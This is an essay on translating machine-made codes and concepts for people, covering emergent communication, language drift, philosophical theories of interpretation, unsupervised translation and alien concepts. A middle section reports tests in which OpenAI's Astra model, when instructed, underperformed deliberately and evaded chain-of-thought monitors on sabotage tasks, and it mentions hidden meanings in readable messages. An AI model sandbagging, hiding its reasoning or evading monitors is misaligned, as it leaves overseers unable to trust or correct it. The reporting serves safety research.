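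A translator who cared only about results would sometimes choose a less accurate translation. In one example, the machine has a word for "hexagon", but the human language only distinguishes shapes with few sides from shapes with many. The listener has to pull one of two levers, depending on the shape's size. The translation "many" gives her the truer belief but leads her to pull the wrong lever. She would pull the right one if told "few". The researchers preferred "many" because they wanted people to understand the machine as well as work with it.

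They also proved a limit on how much reward this preference can lose. In an idealised version of the game, with rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who relies on a translation with mismatch D loses at most √(2D) in expected reward compared with one who knows the speaker's language. If D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. Once D reaches 0.5, the limit is at least 1, the largest possible loss, so it no longer guarantees anything.

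In two games where the speaker had to pick out a colour or a picture of a bird, translating by belief beat a conventional method that chose whichever phrase people used most often in the same situations. With colours, listeners did slightly better with translated neuralese than with people's own descriptions. Translation was harder in a driving game, where two cars that could not see each other had to avoid colliding. The researchers tested whether a listener could tell from a message which of two situations the other driver was in, so guessing would be right half the time. Without translation, machine listeners were right 85% of the time with messages from other machines, and a simulated human listener was right 77% of the time with messages from people. With translation by belief, listeners were right 61% of the time from human to machine and 57% from machine to human, compared with 45%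 in both directions for the conventional method.

So the method worked for colours but did only a little better than chance on the driving messages. It also needs a model of what the machine sends in each situation, a way to sample the possible situations, and people who have played the same game. And it can only choose from phrases that those people used. (Whether a code always has a single right translation is a question for the next section.)

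### From invented codes to language models

Both 2017 studies concern networks that started with no human language, and their findings are still relevant to such machines. In 2017, researchers mostly interpreted machine-made messages by grouping the situations that produced similar messages and labelling the groups by hand. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm that extracts rules of meaning from such messages. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) points out that agents in this field usually invent a code together rather than learn an existing one. People who meet a machine with its own code have to learn an existing one, and the paper cites only a small line of work on that problem, beginning in 2022.

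Other recent studies test whether models that already know human language will keep to it. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that handle both images and text played a game in which one described an image so that the other could pick it out. When researchers explicitly prompted them to, the models developed variants of language that may be more efficient than ordinary language. Models with similar designs and training could also arrive at codes that outside observers found hard to interpret. Capable models can therefore move away from human language, at least when asked to.

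### How a shared language can drift

Language drift is a gradual move away from human language during training. Suppose two copies of a language model train together on a task, send each other messages and receive a reward whenever the task succeeds. They lose nothing if both change their use of a word in the same way, just as the person and the machine with the lamp would lose nothing if both swapped the colours at once. In Lewis's terms, each copy has a reason to conform to the other but not to the people reading their messages, because the reward doesn't depend on whether those people understand.

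Efficiency can also give agents a reason to change their code. *SANEmerg* (2026) describes a system in which agents learn their own messages and send the most useful parts first when bandwidth is limited. The paper reports 46% less bandwidth use than existing methods of emergent communication and up to 28% better performance. Both figures can improve even if people can't read the messages.

One remedy is to reward readability as well. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that train agents to associate what they observe with descriptions in human language, alongside the usual training for reward. Many codes would work equally well, and the language training favours one that people already know. However, checking that the messages look like English may not be enough. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* cites research in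 which messages between language models could appear readable while carrying other meanings, so people also need evidence that the models use the words in their usual sense.

### Messages without words

People lose the shared code much more abruptly if models exchange activations instead of words. Small networks were already learning to send each other lists of numbers by 2016. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of the newer methods, explains that those networks had to learn their messages from nothing, whereas large language models start with rich internal states, which researchers try to line up between models and reuse.

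Sending lists of numbers instead of words is attractive because the lists can hold more information. A model that chooses its next word or piece of a word from 100,000 possibilities can convey at most about 17 bits with it, while a list of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 64,000 bits. Much of that room may hold nothing useful, but the upper limit is thousands of times higher. Kottur and colleagues obtained readable codes by narrowing the channel, so widening it this much seems unlikely to make messages easier to read.

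People might still be able to translate such messages. Andreas and colleagues suggested that their method could apply to any system in which one network encodes information and another decodes it. But a translator working from activations would have to cover everything a language model can represent, which is far more than the positions of two cars.

### How far people can read a model's reasoning

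Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can monitor this text for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this safeguard valuable but "fragile".

The newest measurements suggest they were right. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of its model GPT‑6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and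 it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

Astra's system card, OpenAI's longer technical account of the model, found lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, so the decline is not confined to short or long outputs. Forkast reports that the score for controlling the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It presents this as an improvement, but it makes monitoring less reliable, because text that the model can shape at will is weaker evidence of what the model is computing.

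OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They don't show that Astra behaves worse than Sol. When OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But these are the company's own tests, and a drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model's reasoning has also become harder to monitor.

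It is also unclear whether a changing code explains much of the decline. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. On that account, Astra still writes in a language that people share but leaves more out. Forkast's explanation is that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a network runs some of its layers repeatedly and so does more computation before it writes anything. If Forkast is right, part of the reasoning has moved from words into the network's activations. OpenAI's overview does not mention the technique.

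Translation could help with a code that has drifted, but not with reasoning that a model never writes down. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit its models beyond examining the chain of thought.

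## Translating a language without a dictionary or a bilingual speaker

Andreas and colleagues could translate their networks' messages because people had played the same games, which let the researchers compare each message with what people said in similar situations. Someone who meets a machine with its own language may have only a long record of its messages, with no English to compare them with. Philosophers worked on this problem for human languages long before anyone built such machines.

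### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object*, the American philosopher Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who has to translate the language of an isolated people without an interpreter, a task he called radical translation. The linguist can observe only what reaches the speakers' senses and how they behave. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

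The linguist can't learn much more by watching alone. Suppose three sentences of the language really mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". When a speaker volunteers one of them, the linguist can't tell whether he would also have accepted the others. So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees, which requires knowing the words for yes and no. If the answers are "Evet" and "Yok", Quine suggests finding out which means yes by repeating the speaker's own statements back to him, because he will probably agree with what he has just said. The linguist can also reply to the speaker with each word and see which one he takes more calmly.

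After that, the linguist can work out which stimulations would prompt the speaker to assent to a sentence and which to dissent. Quine called the two sets together the sentence's stimulus meaning. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, but this doesn't settle what "gavagai" refers to. Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* quotes Quine's point that the word might apply to brief stages of rabbits, or to attached rabbit parts. Anyone who sees a rabbit also sees a stage of one and several of its parts, so the speaker would assent at the same moments whichever the word meant. The linguist chooses whole rabbits because he assumes that the speaker is enough like him to have a short word for them.

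Quine's general thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is that two manuals for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still translate the same sentence in ways that no reasonable standard would count as equivalent. The manuals have less room to differ on sentences directly linked to what speakers can see and hear.

The thesis covers all possible evidence about speech, so collecting more would not help. But the thesis may matter less than it seems for people who mainly want a machine to act differently. The linguist will look in the same place when someone shouts "Gavagai", whether he takes it to mean a rabbit or a rabbit stage. A more practical danger is that two translation manuals agree on everything observed so far but differ on the next message. More evidence can distinguish between them, but people may not get it in time.

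### Davidson's principle of charity

In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson took up a similar problem, which he called radical interpretation. His interpreter has to work out both what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean, and can't observe either directly. Suppose the speaker looks out at a dry street and sincerely says a sentence the interpreter doesn't know. It might mean "it is dry", or it might mean "it is raining" and the speaker is wrong. An interpreter who was free to attribute strange beliefs to the speaker could make any translation fit any evidence.

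Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into two parts. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are broadly consistent (coherence) and that the speaker mostly believes what the interpreter would believe in the same surroundings (correspondence). So if the speaker holds a sentence true when it is dry, the sentence probably means "it is dry".

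Quine's linguist assumes that the speaker has senses like his own, has some way of agreeing and disagreeing, and divides the world into things in a similar way. Davidson's interpreter also assumes that the speaker is mostly rational and mostly right, an assumption known as charity. Machines may not satisfy either set of assumptions. But charity works quite well on the representative in "Autofac", which insists that people need milk when they have just refused it. A charitable interpreter would look for a sense of "need" that makes the statement true. This could have led O'Neill to what the network meant by the word, and so to the facts it would respond to.

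Charity helps less with the fusion controller, because people cannot perceive a magnetic field and so cannot judge what they would believe in the controller's place. Charity can also hide a fault. If a machine's temperature sensor sits in a draught, the machine will keep sending its signal for "cold" in warm rooms, and a charitable interpreter may decide that the signal means "draughty".

### Translation from unpaired text

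Computer scientists have a version of the task called unsupervised machine translation, in which a program gets plenty of text in two languages but no translations between them. Programs usually go through steps like these:

1. For each language separately, the program gives every word a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so each language becomes a cloud of points.
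2. The program looks for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that lays one cloud over the other. Words that land close together form a rough dictionary.
3. The program learns to restore sentences that someone has deliberately damaged, for instance by dropping or reordering words. This step, called denoising, teaches it what a well-formed sentence looks like.
4. In back-translation, the program translates a real English sentence into the other language, probably badly, and then learns to recover the original from its own bad translation. It does the same in the other direction and repeats the process as both directions improve.

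The alignment step depends on the two languages having the same overall pattern. Suppose two languages have three words each, and a program matches words only by how often they occur. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair the words. If the frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in both languages, only one pairing matches every frequency. If they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the rarest words still go together, but the two common words can be paired either way, and counting words in more text won't show which pairing is correct.

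Combinations of words can break such ties. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three Welsh sentences about which animal ate which: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The English text has four sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat tiny crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" is the only word that appears twice in one Welsh sentence, so it matches "sharks". The other animal that sharks eat is salmon, so "eog" is salmon, and "bennog", which salmon eat, has to be herring.

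All of this assumes that both sets of text describe roughly the same world. Suppose English speakers mention fish, ships and storms with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the other people mention storms most and fish least. Matching words by frequency still gives exactly one answer, but it wrongly translates their word for "storm" as "fish" and their word for "fish" as "storm".

These methods have worked for language pairs such as English and French, and even for the programming languages Python and Java, as Goldwasser and colleagues note. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried them on a code that AI agents had invented, and they believe they were the first to do so without paired data. One agent received a photograph and sent a message of six symbols from a set of 64, and a second agent had to pick the photograph out of ten.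 After training, the second agent picked correctly 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the photographs were. The researchers then adapted a language model to both the agents' messages and English captions for photographs from the same collection, without matching captions to messages.

They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation.

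| What the system translated into English | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Messages from trained agents, across four versions of the game | 6.1 to 9.2 |
| Chinese captions, as a check on the method | 5.65 |
| Messages from untrained agents | 0.07 |

The translations often named the main object in the photograph but sometimes added things that weren't there, such as a computer mouse. The low Chinese score, from a much smaller set of captions, suggests that the method worked poorly even between two human languages. The near-zero score for untrained agents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their translations apparently bore almost no resemblance to English captions. Fluent captions for the wrong photographs would have been a harder comparison, since they would share a few phrases with the right captions by chance.

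The agents also had more in common with people than most machines would. Both used a vision network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and the English text described the kind of scenes they discussed. Even so, different training runs seem to have produced unrelated codes, so a translator built for one run might not work on the next.

### Christiano's Klingon problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* (2020) what people should do when a machine has already learned both languages. Suppose developers train a language model on plenty of text in English and in Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, but have no paired text and no bilingual speakers. The model becomes fluent in both. It has presumably learned a lot about what Klingon sentences mean, but training rewarded it only for predicting text,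 not for translating.

Christiano wanted a training objective that makes the model explain meanings as well as it can, but he didn't demand perfect translations. Where English has no equivalent for a word, he was happy for the model to explain that the word refers to a small animal, perhaps something like a frog, and that the model isn't sure. As far as he knew, existing methods of unsupervised translation could not produce a model that described its uncertainty this way, and he saw no reason to expect them to draw out everything the model had learned.

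Two standard methods for aligning language models don't help much either. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. People who know no Klingon cannot tell which of two explanations of a Klingon sentence is better, so they may reward whichever sounds more plausible.

The other method is debate. Two models defend different answers in front of a human judge, ideally breaking their disagreement into smaller questions until the judge can settle one. But suppose one model claims that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" and the other says "minor success". They could quote passages that contain the word, but each passage is weak evidence, and reading it depends on other Klingon words whose meanings they may also dispute. The models may not even be able to produce the passages, just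 as a person who speaks Spanish and English can't recall every sentence that taught her what a Spanish word means.

Christiano chose translation as a simple case of a wider problem, in which a model has intuitions that only a huge amount of data supports. His other example is a model that reports a hunch that a business plan will make a lot of money. A user who ignores such hunches may lose out to competitors who follow them. But anyone who does follow them can judge the model only by results, and models trained on measured results tend to corrupt the measurements. Hiring experts works only while some human has the knowledge, and a model that learns from its own experiments may know things that no human does.

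He offered what he called a "vague hope", which has four steps:

1. While training the main model, developers also train a helper model that explains Klingon phrases in English.
2. They show a person part of a Klingon text, and the person uses the helper to guess the next word.
3. Training adjusts the helper so that the person's guesses improve.
4. A person then uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and these judgments train a translator.

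A person who understands a text should be better at predicting how it continues, but a helper can improve the person's guesses without explaining the text. One reader gave the example of a list of fruit in which the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell the person the next word, or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. In both cases the person would guess correctly without getting a true account of the text. Another reader replied that wrong meanings should usually lead to wrong guesses, though perhaps not often enough to correct the helper.

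Christiano had seen the difficulty. He wrote that the scheme depends on the right prior over helpers (a preference for some helpers over others before any data comes in), and that he had no credible way to specify one. A later reply, apparently his, was a little more hopeful about translation, suggesting that a crude preference for helpers that mostly explain terms might be enough because it wouldn't need to favour any particular meaning.

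Readers also proposed alternatives. In one, two models would debate by each producing a whole English–Klingon dictionary, and a judge would decide which dictionary helped more with a random passage. The reply was that repeating this throughout training would take too many resources, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a translator knows, so a dictionary alone isn't enough to translate Spanish well, for example. Another proposal was to have the model complete a sentence in which researchers announce what a Klingon phrase means. A critic answered that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon, which may be less than the model knows.

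A third reader suggested training the translator to continue a partly translated text with Klingon to which the model assigns high probability. But a translator could do very well at this by ignoring the English and writing a typical Klingon continuation.

Language models in 2026 translate well between many human languages, but their training text contains many translations. Christiano's problem is what to do when there are none.

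### When a record of messages might be enough

Christiano asked how to get a translation out of a model that understands both languages, while Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether the text contains enough information to determine a translation. They belong to Project CETI, which hopes to decode sperm whale communication. They define a correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both Whale and English would give. She might have to translate some exchanges as "something about echolocation", because English has no words for what the whales sense (a problem the next section covers).

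The theory makes three main assumptions. The first is that a correct translator exists within a known set of candidates. The second is that every candidate is one-to-one, so it never gives two different messages the same translation. The third is that researchers have a way to score how plausible any English sentence is as a translation, which the paper calls a broad prior. This prior must never give a correct translation a probability of zero. A language model with a suitable prompt might supply the scores. The theory doesn't assume that whales talk about the same things as people. The program picks the candidate whose translations have the highest combined plausibility.

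Translating without a dictionary or a bilingual speaker can work because a mistranslation tends to make later text implausible. In one example, a translator turns "reef" into "ocean basin", but the next sentence mentions many sea turtles, which live around reefs and not in deep basins. A language model scored the original passage as about 10,000 times more probable than the one with the error. Changing "reef" to "basin" in both sentences helped, but the original was still about 1,000 times more probable. The translator could go on to change the turtles too, but the researchers expect that later text would eventually expose the error.

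In one of their two mathematical models, a certain share α of all sentences is nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator risks producing one of these sentences each time it makes a mistake. If α is 0.1, the chance of making 100 independent mistakes without producing nonsense is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. The researchers prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

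error ≤ (6/α) × max(1/m, 16/|T|) × ln(6|Θ|/δ)

where the error is the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong, m is the number of messages in the record, |T| is roughly how many different messages the language contains, and |Θ| is the number of candidate translators. They also prove that no method can do better in general by more than a constant factor.

The second model treats a language as a network of facts, like the one about who eats whom. The source language has r things to talk about and English has n. Each thing takes part in d facts on average, and α now measures how far the two networks agree. The error is at most of the order of

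log n/(α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n/m)

Collecting more messages shrinks the second term but not the first, because some ambiguities remain however long the researchers listen. The first term shrinks as d grows, because fewer wrong matchings fit a language in which each thing appears in many facts. Translating a richer language therefore requires less common ground. If the agreement α halves, d must quadruple to keep the first term the same.

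The result applies as much to a machine's code as to whale calls. Messages that have little connection with one another, such as "I'm here", would be harder to translate from a record alone than a complex language. But both models use random patterns that no real language follows, and the experiments used artificial languages, with only nine or ten things to talk about in the network model. The theorems show that a record can contain enough information to identify the translator, but not that any computer could find it in a reasonable time. The theory also assumes that a correct translator exists, which rules out Quine's thesis.

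### Sperm whales

Sperm whales communicate partly in codas, which are short, patterned sequences of clicks. Families belong to clans, each with its own dialect. According to *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026), codas vary in rhythm and in the sound of the individual clicks, which includes patterns that resemble vowels. Researchers don't yet know what the codas encode.

Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, analysed 1,952 codas and found that the sound of the clicks helps to predict the form of a whole coda even when its timing is known. The last two codas in a sequence also predicted the next one better than the last alone, so the order of codas seems to carry some information. But tunes have that kind of structure too, so it doesn't show that codas can be translated. The study is a preprint by two independent researchers and did not examine what codas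 mean.

The first bound gives a rough idea of how small that collection is. This estimate treats each coda as one message, sets α to its most favourable value of 0.5, and requires a 99% chance that the error is at most 10%. Even if whales had an enormous repertoire, 1,952 messages would guarantee this only with fewer than about 20,000 candidate translators. Matching eight words to eight meanings gives 8! = 40,320 candidates. A real search might do much better than this guarantee, but it would probably still need far more recordings.

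### Testing a translation that nobody can check

Biologists often test their ideas about animal calls by playing a call to the animals and watching what they do. This method, called playback, is the counterpart of Quine's linguist asking "Gavagai?", and it can show that two calls have different effects. It can also do harm. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) cites studies in which male sperm whales broke off dives after hearing killer whales, and in which long exposure to predator sounds led song sparrows to produce 40% fewer young. Playback may also create the behaviour it is supposed to reveal.

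They argue that researchers can learn a lot without experiments at this stage. If one playback experiment costs as much as 2,400 observations, a team that only observes could spend a quarter of the money and still, with 99% probability, come within about 0.05 of the experimenters' error on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation even assumes that experiments are very informative. But the result depends heavily on the price of an experiment. If it costs no more than an observation, the same formula allows a gap of more than 2, which rules nothing out on a scale from 0 to 1. People can often send test signals to a machine, or to a simulated copy of it, almost for free, so they have much less reason to do without experiments.

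Andreas and colleagues tested their driving networks with a kind of playback. They replayed a person's recorded actions to a network, along with the person's translated messages, and measured how well the network drove alongside the recording. This tested whether the network could use the messages, while their other test measured whether a listener formed the right beliefs.

Paradise and colleagues propose a test called ShufflEval for cases where playback is impossible or harmful. A program translates each turn of a conversation without access to the other turns. A judge then compares the translated turns in their original order with a shuffled version and picks the one that makes more sense. A translator that invents fluent sentences for each turn should score about 0.5, because nothing makes the invented sentences follow from one another.

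The researchers tested this on languages for which they had reference translations. Fifteen OpenAI models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little available text, such as Tulu and Yakut, and GPT-5 judged the order of the paragraphs. The table shows how closely ShufflEval scores agreed with scores based on the references, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The second test used ten languages that GPT-5 had invented to be quite unlike human ones.

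| What the researchers compared | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average scores of the languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For single pairs of an article and a translator, the correlation was only 0.54, so the test is better at ranking translators than at checking one translation. The translators also received a full description of each invented language, which nobody has for whales. Even a perfect translator would score 0.5 on the calls of cows that only repeat "I'm here, where are you?", because the calls make equal sense in any order.

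A translator that is consistently wrong can also pass this test. If it swapped "great success" and "minor success" everywhere, many conversations would probably read just as well, and the original order would still make more sense than the shuffled one. Goldwasser and colleagues raised the same worry about two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

Another internal check uses reasoning instead of order. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, require that a person reach the same answer whether she translates the machine's conclusion or translates what the machine started from and draws the conclusion herself. If the answers differ, the translation or the person's idea of how the machine reasons is wrong.

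In their example, a machine receives two numbers that describe a printed digit, which is always 0 or 1, and returns one number. In the intended translation, the first number represents whether the digit is a 1, the second whether it is red, and the output whether it is even. Both routes then agree in every case. But they also agree if someone reverses the translation, reading the first number as whether the digit is a 0 and the output as whether it is odd.

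| Machine receives | Machine returns | Intended translation | Reversed translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | A red 0 is even | A red 1 is odd |
| (0, 0) | 1 | A 0 that isn't red is even | A 1 that isn't red is odd |
| (1, 0) | 0 | A 1 that isn't red is not even | A 0 that isn't red is not odd |

Every statement in both columns is true, so reasoning inside the system cannot show which translation is right. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that a term and its translation apply to the same objects. Here, showing the machine a single printed 0 is enough to settle the question. If the machine's first number is 0, the intended translation is right, and if it is 1, the reversed one is. This test requires people to know what the machine is observing, which is easy with a printed digit but much harder with a plasma or the activations inside a language model.

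## Concepts that only one side has

The right translation of the digit machine and the reversed one both depend on English having a word for what each number represents. If a number stood for a distinction that people have never drawn, showing the machine a printed 0 would not help translate it.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have "alien content", which no human word or combination of words expresses. In their main example, people in one community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else, and it picks out one crucial factor. The instances it lists include some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. If the factor is an undiscovered disease, people only lack a name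 for it. But it might cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category they have, and then they would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

This is still a fairly mild case, because the system sorts things into kinds, as English words do, and people might learn the new kind by studying its instances. The second example is a map-making system that can redesign its own methods. It adopts projections that people find less and less natural, uses non-Euclidean geometry, and mixes spatial relations with temporal and political ones. Its maps have no equivalent of names or sentences, and eventually nobody can recognise them as maps.

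Even a system that writes English might not mean what a person would mean by the same words. Cappelen and Dever make this point about GPT-3, an early language model. Later models' responses to English instructions are much better evidence of shared meaning.

Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that radical interpretation will always produce some translation, as a follower of Quine and Davidson might claim. First, an interpreter might see that a system sorts objects intelligently but find no human category that matches its sorting. Second, and more importantly in their view, the method relies on the speaker's beliefs, desires or rational actions, and an AI system may have none. The data-mining system doesn't want anything, so there is little for an interpreter to apply the principle of charity to.

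A missing concept also limits the rules that people can give a machine. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. Cappelen and Dever point out that nobody can give this exact rule to a system that lacks the concepts of injury and harm. A fusion controller that measures only a plasma and its magnets presumably lacks them. Its makers can still protect people by limiting the current in its coils, but they have to foresee each danger themselves because the controller cannot recognise a new kind of harm.

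### Bridging and integration

Bridging is one of two responses Cappelen and Dever suggest for cases where translation is impossible. It means finding the human content that best corresponds to the machine's. Sometimes a similar content is enough, or one that covers part of the original, as a description covers part of what a painting shows. In harder cases, people can look for a content that plays the same role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, while "I am in pain" is a statement. Neither translates the other, but a listener who treats "ouch" as "I am in pain" will rarely go wrong.

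To write the rule against harm, people could look for a concept the machine already has that depends on facts about human flourishing, and use it in place of "harm". As with rival translation manuals, the risk is that the two concepts may match in ordinary situations but differ in unusual ones, when people may need the rule most.

The second remedy, integration, is for people to acquire the machine's content themselves. Suppose they coin the word "gloobish" for whatever makes a system's red light flash. They could defer to the system in two ways:

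- In semantic deference, the system is part of the word's definition. "Gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes".
- In metasemantic deference, the system only settles which property the word stands for. If the system is picking out property P, "gloobish" simply means P. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives words their meanings.)

If engineers rewired the light to respond to something else, "gloobish" would apply to different things under the first definition but would still stand for P under the second. Semantic deference is easy, but it gives people little more than a way to quote the machine. Metasemantic deference would make P part of their own language, but Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that it works with machines. Deferring to someone may involve respecting their knowledge, and a machine may not know anything. If the machine's contents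 come from causal contact with other users of its language, people might acquire them by interacting with it for a while. If they come from conventions of truthfulness and trust, and the machine cannot take part in such conventions, people may be unable to acquire them.

### Davidson's objection and Wittgenstein's lion

Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense. If people could not translate anything a creature produced, they would have no reason to call it a language, because any evidence that they cannot interpret an activity is equally evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson also rejected the idea that it could count as a language because its sentences fit the world. He held that fitting the world only means being true, and that people understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be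 true by translating it, as when they say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if snow is white.

Davidson did accept smaller gaps, where one language has a word with no equivalent in another. People can recognise such a gap because they can translate most of what surrounds it. The data-mining example seems to be such a gap, since people can identify the patients, the birds and the weather even if they cannot see what connects them. Davidson disagrees with Cappelen and Dever much more about the map-maker.

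If nobody can recognise the maps as maps, Davidson could fairly ask why anyone should think they represent anything. One answer is that a robot carrying them reaches its destinations, and gets lost when someone alters them. This would be good evidence that the maps carry information about the terrain, though Davidson might reply that the groove in a key also carries information about the lock. People who only want to steer the robot could experiment with the maps without settling that dispute.

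Cappelen and Dever accept part of Davidson's demand. They imagine someone who claims, based on where its quartz crystals are, that a pet rock is saying it's snowing, and they agree that not just any feature can give a thing meaning. Their test is whether something in the machine plays a role like the one content plays for people, such as explaining actions or guiding the assessment of reasoning. This requires some common ground, but less than translation does. So Davidson's argument remains a strong reason to doubt any claim that a machine is entirely alien, but it doesn't rule out particular concepts that people lack.

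Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Cappelen and Dever take him to mean that a lion's form of life is too different from ours. They are more optimistic than he was about understanding lions, which seem to resemble people in many relevant ways, but less optimistic about the living ocean in Stanislaw Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no obvious goals. Wittgenstein's prediction seems too strong, because a lion's word for prey would probably be easy to learn. But he was right that what a creature does and needs affects which distinctions are useful to it.

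AI systems plausibly have no appetites or fears, so in some respects they are less like people than lions are. But people train them to draw human distinctions, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones or recognising stop signs, which makes them more like people than pets are in other respects. Cappelen and Dever therefore describe present systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien". Their argument is strongest for systems built to draw such distinctions, and it probably fits language models trained on human writing even better than the image classifiers they had in mind. It is weaker for a program trained only to win at chess.

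### New words for the gaps

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* depicts human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and proposes neologisms, or new words, for the concepts that only one side has. A new word could convey a human concept to a machine or a machine concept to people. (The paper also rejects the idea that the gap will close by itself as models grow, which is a question for the next section.)

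New words could also help where human and machine concepts seem to overlap. OpenAI researchers found that a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept sentiment<sub>M</sub> would remind people that it may differ from what they mean by sentiment.

The paper tests the idea on language models with a method that has three steps:

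1. Researchers add a word to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding, or list of numbers, starts as a copy of the one for an ordinary word such as "ensure".
2. They put the new word into ordinary prompts. Each prompt comes with a preferred response, which shows the concept, and a rejected one, which doesn't.
3. They adjust the new embedding to make the preferred responses more probable compared with the rejected ones, and leave every other weight in the model fixed.

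If E<sub>w</sub> is the new embedding, x a prompt, y<sup>+</sup> the preferred response and y<sup>−</sup> the rejected one, training looks for the E<sub>w</sub> that minimises

average of L(x, y<sup>+</sup>, y<sup>−</sup>)

where the loss L falls as the model comes to favour y<sup>+</sup> over y<sup>−</sup>. In early trials both responses became less probable and the model's text degenerated, so the researchers added a term to L that rewards making y<sup>+</sup> more probable in its own right.

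Since only one embedding changes, the model behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the new word. But because the other weights are fixed, a new word can presumably use only distinctions that those weights already make possible. It might help a language model use a concept of harm that it already has in some form, but it would not give the concept to a model that lacks it.

In the first experiment, on length, the researchers used 700 instructions to train a new word that replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. None of the responses that Gemma, a small Google model, gave to the test instructions fell within the requested range without the new word, but many did with it. Asked for a tiramisu recipe of at least 600 words, Gemma wrote one that was 344 words too short when given the ordinary prompt and one within the limits when the prompt included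 the new word.

Another new word was meant to make responses more varied. The researchers had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within 40 guesses more than 99% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. The word greatly increased that chance.

Both of those words carried human concepts to the machine. To carry a concept from the machine to humans, the researchers trained a new word on responses that Gemma had scored highly. They then asked for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" responses, with the new word in place of "good". Gemma gave the results average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively, which is a small gap. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, and when the researchers used the new word to ask for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe,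 it refused to give one.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a newer version of Gemma. They trained a separate word for each of seven concepts and then asked the model what each word meant, which they call self-verbalization. To check the answers, they replaced the new word in a prompt with either Gemma's own synonym for it or a longer description that another model had compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

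| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
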